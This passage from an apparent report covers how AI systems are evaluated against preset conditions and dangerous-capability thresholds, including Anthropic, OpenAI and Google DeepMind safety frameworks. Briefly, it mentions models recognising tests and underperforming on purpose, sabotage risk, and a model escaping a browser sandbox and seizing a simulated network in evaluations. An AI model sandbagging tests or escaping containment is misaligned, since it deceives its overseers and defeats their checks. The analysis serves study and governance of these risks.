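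A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building a test from an organisation's own objectives. This method would suit the retailer better than a public benchmark, though the retailer would still have to set its own limits.

The FDA's approach is the closest of these four to scientific preregistration, because an outside body sees the conditions before the company has the results. The EU's approach covers many more systems but depends on providers to set demanding thresholds for themselves.

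### When the conditions turn out to be wrong

People who write conditions in advance know less than they will after the test. They may set a limit too low, overlook a serious harm or rely on a grader that turns out to be faulty. The world may also change in the meantime. Critics of preregistration likewise complain that it ties researchers to a plan they would no longer defend.

Clinical researchers deal with this by amending the plan openly. Suppose the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60 a week before the test. The right outcome is now different for many of the 5,000 requests, so the audit team works out the new outcomes and adds a note to the specification with the date, the reason, the name of the person who approved the change and a statement that nobody has seen any results. It also keeps the old version so that anyone can compare the two.

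Article 9 of the AI Act describes risk management as a continuous process with regular updates, and the Australian standard tells agencies to reconsider their metrics as a system develops. Neither provision justifies changing a limit once the score is known.

Some faults are found only because of the results. Suppose the agent gets 4,530 requests right, 11 short of the pass mark, and its developers then find that the grader rejected 30 correct refunds because of a rounding error in the sales tax. The complaint is legitimate, and correcting those grades would bring the total to 4,560. But the developers looked only at requests where the agent had lost marks, so they would have missed any wrong refunds that the same grader passed.

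The audit team should therefore correct the grader, apply it to all 5,000 requests, and have people check a random sample of the passes. It should publish both the original and the corrected result. If the corrected result would change the decision, the safest course is to treat the repaired specification as a new version and test the agent on fresh requests. At three minutes a request, each reviewer would need 250 hours to work out the right outcomes for another 5,000. If the retailer can't afford that, it could put the agent into service with staff approving every payment, and use their decisions to build the next test set.

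Because the conditions can miss a danger that nobody listed, they should be the minimum for a release, and a person with a good reason should be able to delay it even when the system has met them all. OpenAI's update had met the existing conditions, so following them strictly would have led to the same mistake. A late objection can delay a release unnecessarily or be an excuse to block a product that someone dislikes, so it also needs a written reason. But a mistaken delay is usually easier to undo than a release that has already harmed people, so a company can let late reasons stop a release without letting them excuse a failed test.

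## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The retailer could set a limit on wrongful refunds because it could count them and afford a few, but nobody can set such a limit for a biological weapon that might kill millions. For dangers on this scale, the developers of the most capable models base their conditions on what a model can do, even if it has never done any harm.

These conditions are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a named capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, usually before releasing the model and sometimes before developing it further. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. For models at that level, Anthropic promises filters against dangerous requests, controls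 on who can get exemptions from the filters, and security against model theft.

People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A commitment also gives staff a reason to build safeguards early, because a launch may depend on them. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed more accurate filters for dangerous biology to comply with its own policy.

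### Why a weak test gives false comfort

Poor preparation lowers a developer's score on an ordinary product test. On a test for a dangerous ability, however, the developer hopes for a low score and can easily get one by making little effort. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for instance by improving the prompt, supplying software tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further on the task. If elicitation is poor, a model's failure at a task is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve with it.

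Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack 30 per cent of the time with good tools, but only 2 per cent of the time with a plain prompt. An evaluator who tries the plain prompt ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures. With good tools, that chance is 3 per cent. Running the plain prompt thousands of times would give a precise estimate of 2 per cent, but that would be far below the success rate of an attacker who has the tools.

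An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked needs only one success, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a better metric here than the average success rate. At 2 per cent per attempt, 100 independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. A test understates the danger if the prompt is weak or if the model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

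### Ruling an ability out and showing that it is there

Few tests work well both for ruling out a dangerous ability and for showing that a model has it. To rule the ability out, an evaluator needs a task that any dangerous model would almost certainly pass, such as a quiz on basic laboratory methods. To show that a model has the ability, the evaluator needs a task that a harmless model would almost certainly fail, such as completing a realistic project from start to finish.

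In this invented example, an evaluator thinks at first that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick quiz | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Realistic project | 50% | 1% | 11% | 93% |

The quiz is very useful while models fail it, but a pass adds little to what the evaluator already knows. Passing the project is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but a model that fails it still has an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous.

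Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biological risk tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

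Cybersecurity is easier to test in this respect, because an evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network and see within hours whether it gets in.

### Buffers and early-warning levels

Developers test models at intervals, and models improve between tests. A developer that acts only when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold may find that the model crossed it months ago. The developer can guard against this with a safety buffer, which means acting while models are still some distance below the threshold.

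Developers can measure the distance in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by any gains in efficiency. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the developer tests every t years, a buffer of b is wide enough only if

gᵗ < b

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so g is 9. With a test every six months, models grow threefold between tests, and a sixfold buffer is enough. If progress doubles in speed, g becomes 81 and models grow ninefold between tests, more than the buffer covers. A fixed buffer can therefore fail when AI speeds up its own development, which is one of the dangers the thresholds are meant to detect.

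The calculation also depends on how much ability a given increase in effective compute brings, which evaluators don't know with any precision. Developers can instead set a second, lower threshold as an early warning. When a model reaches it, the developer tests more thoroughly and prepares the stronger safeguards. Early warnings that come too soon waste time and money, but a developer can scale the response to the evidence.

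### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left higher levels largely undefined. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before models reached the next level.

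The first version also had specific rules for testing, including an evaluation every three months and a sixfold buffer. In its log of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year, which it reported in October 2024:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy without first updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
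- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the last two lapses weakened the evidence that the models were below the thresholds. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, and outsiders probably could not have discovered them on their own.

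Version 2.0, published at the same time, relaxed some of these rules. Anthropic had to run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. The new version dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure, and it asked for informal forecasts instead. It also stopped relying on tests named in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Fixed tests can miss new risks or be triggered by harmless abilities, but an argument is easier to slant towards a desired conclusion than a test score is.

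In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. By its own account, it was often very unsure whether models near a threshold had crossed it, and in such cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguous tests. A developer that must apply safeguards unless it can rule out the danger will apply them earlier if its tests are poor, rather than delaying them until it can prove that the model is dangerous.

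### The 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, the hardest threshold to judge was the one for AI that does AI research. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model reached the level called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. But ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that Anthropic called "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models this capable.

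Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 protections, but much stronger security, meant to stop theft by hostile states, is now only a recommendation to the industry.

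Instead of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over its competitors and couldn't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It would also delay one if all competitors with such models could make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than theirs.

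Outside reviewers have assessed the new reports. In the first report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it clarified the new research threshold (version 3.1) and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request outside reviews (version 3.2). In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (version 3.3). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

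### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A model meets Anthropic's current research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, relative to both the pace expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace seen without it. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

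Version 3.4 settled a case that earlier wording had left open. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, growth would now fall to threefold without AI tools, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration.

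This threshold is very hard to measure. In August Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. No one can estimate the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

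On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold allows for expected progress. Allowing for it is reasonable because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores. But outsiders can't check forecasts they can't see, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from disclosing some of them.

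Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, check its models' behaviour systematically, and have outsiders review its reports on this work. On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that month by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law should require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies, and should limit the speed of AI development.

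### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The current version has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up entirely new ones. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm by itself before release.

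Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations for them and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lower levels trigger assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk once the risk becomes significant. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

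| Framework | Main thresholds | What reaching one triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Anthropic's own planned safeguards and reports, with stronger measures recommended to the industry |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical, for each type of risk | Safeguards before deployment for High, and during development as well for Critical |
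| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Proportionate steps at the tracked level, and the strictest governance at the critical one |

The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Cybersecurity is central to OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of its own, as Williams and Freund point out. They suggest that Anthropic may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An advance in a model's hacking ability can therefore trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards without reaching any of Anthropic's thresholds.

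OpenAI may change its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't state how certain it must be that safeguards work, and that it hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical models.

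METR compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 covered accountability and policy updates, but only eight included conditions for halting development, and only seven covered elicitation. Without a standard for elicitation, a company could technically comply with its policy using weak tests.

### The first Critical rating

OpenAI applied its highest capability level, Critical, for the first time in 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development,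 had reached this level. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

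The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI then decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient, partly because Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, since real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other layers of defence, including filters and bans.

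Three months later the UK's AI Security Institute provided outside evidence by having three models attack Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault stopping its twelfth. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

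Twelve successes in twelve attempts show, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It is most relevant to the second condition, because the models had to find their own route through a well-protected target. But the result comes from only one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the simulation had no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

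Switching off the safeguards was right for this purpose, because a capability threshold concerns what a model could do if they failed. Leaving them on would have measured the model's ability and the quality of its safeguards together. To learn how dangerous the public version is, evaluators would have to repeat the attack with the safeguards on and people trying to get around them.

### The dispute over revised thresholds

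Some people lost trust in Anthropic because of the rewrite. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its commitment to pause look more binding than it was. They think Anthropic did give that impression and failed to correct it.

Several changes to the policy could also suggest that Anthropic loosened its commitments as its models came close to triggering them. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to survive and spread without human help would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after saying that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. It also dropped the accompanying requirement to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable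 level.

Anthropic gives a reason for each change. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. Its main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security levels alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the strictest level as "currently not possible".

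Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. They also note that the pause commitment was never absolute, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. They reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, and they still worry that it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they prefer an honest account of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would not keep. They think the new reports are valuable, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

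The timing of the changes isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic weakened its policy to suit itself. A company often discovers that a threshold is badly defined only when a model gets close to it, which is also when the threshold becomes a burden. Anthropic's declaration in November is some evidence that it doesn't simply redefine thresholds to avoid them, since it could have waited for clearer data. But declaring a crossing has much milder consequences for the company now that it no longer implies a pause. Anthropic has kept its existing protections and publishes its old policies, so readers can trace each change. It could reduce suspicion further by reporting, after every revision, whether its latest models would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one.

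### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A developer could instead set a limit on the estimated risk itself. For the misuse of a weapon-making ability, a simple estimate of the expected deaths per year is

N × b × u × D

where N is the number of groups that try, b the share that get past the safeguards, u the increase in their chance of success because of the model, and D the number of deaths if they succeed. With 20 groups, a 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, a 1 per cent increase in the chance of success and 100,000 deaths, the estimate is 1,000 deaths a year.

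Only u depends mainly on the model's ability. If better filters cut b from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the risk falls by 90 per cent, but the model still exceeds a capability threshold by the same amount. Under a limit on risk, the developer gets credit for the improvement, and the size of the danger is taken into account. Such a limit also applies to a model of modest ability that many people could misuse.

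Nobody knows these numbers well. If each of the first three could be three times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from about 37 to 27,000 deaths a year. A developer who wanted to release the model could choose values at the low end and defend each one. A capability threshold leaves less room for this because evaluators can at least test an ability directly, but it can still leave plenty, as the research threshold does.

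The three frameworks combine the two approaches. Developers use a capability threshold to decide when to investigate further, and a judgement about risk to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is acceptable, and Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. None of these standards is numerical, so two careful people could disagree about whether a developer had met one, even with the same evidence.

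A developer must also decide whether to count all the risk its model poses or only what it adds to the risk from other developers' models. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company can argue that it adds almost nothing to the danger, even though together they create all of it. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk from other companies' models.
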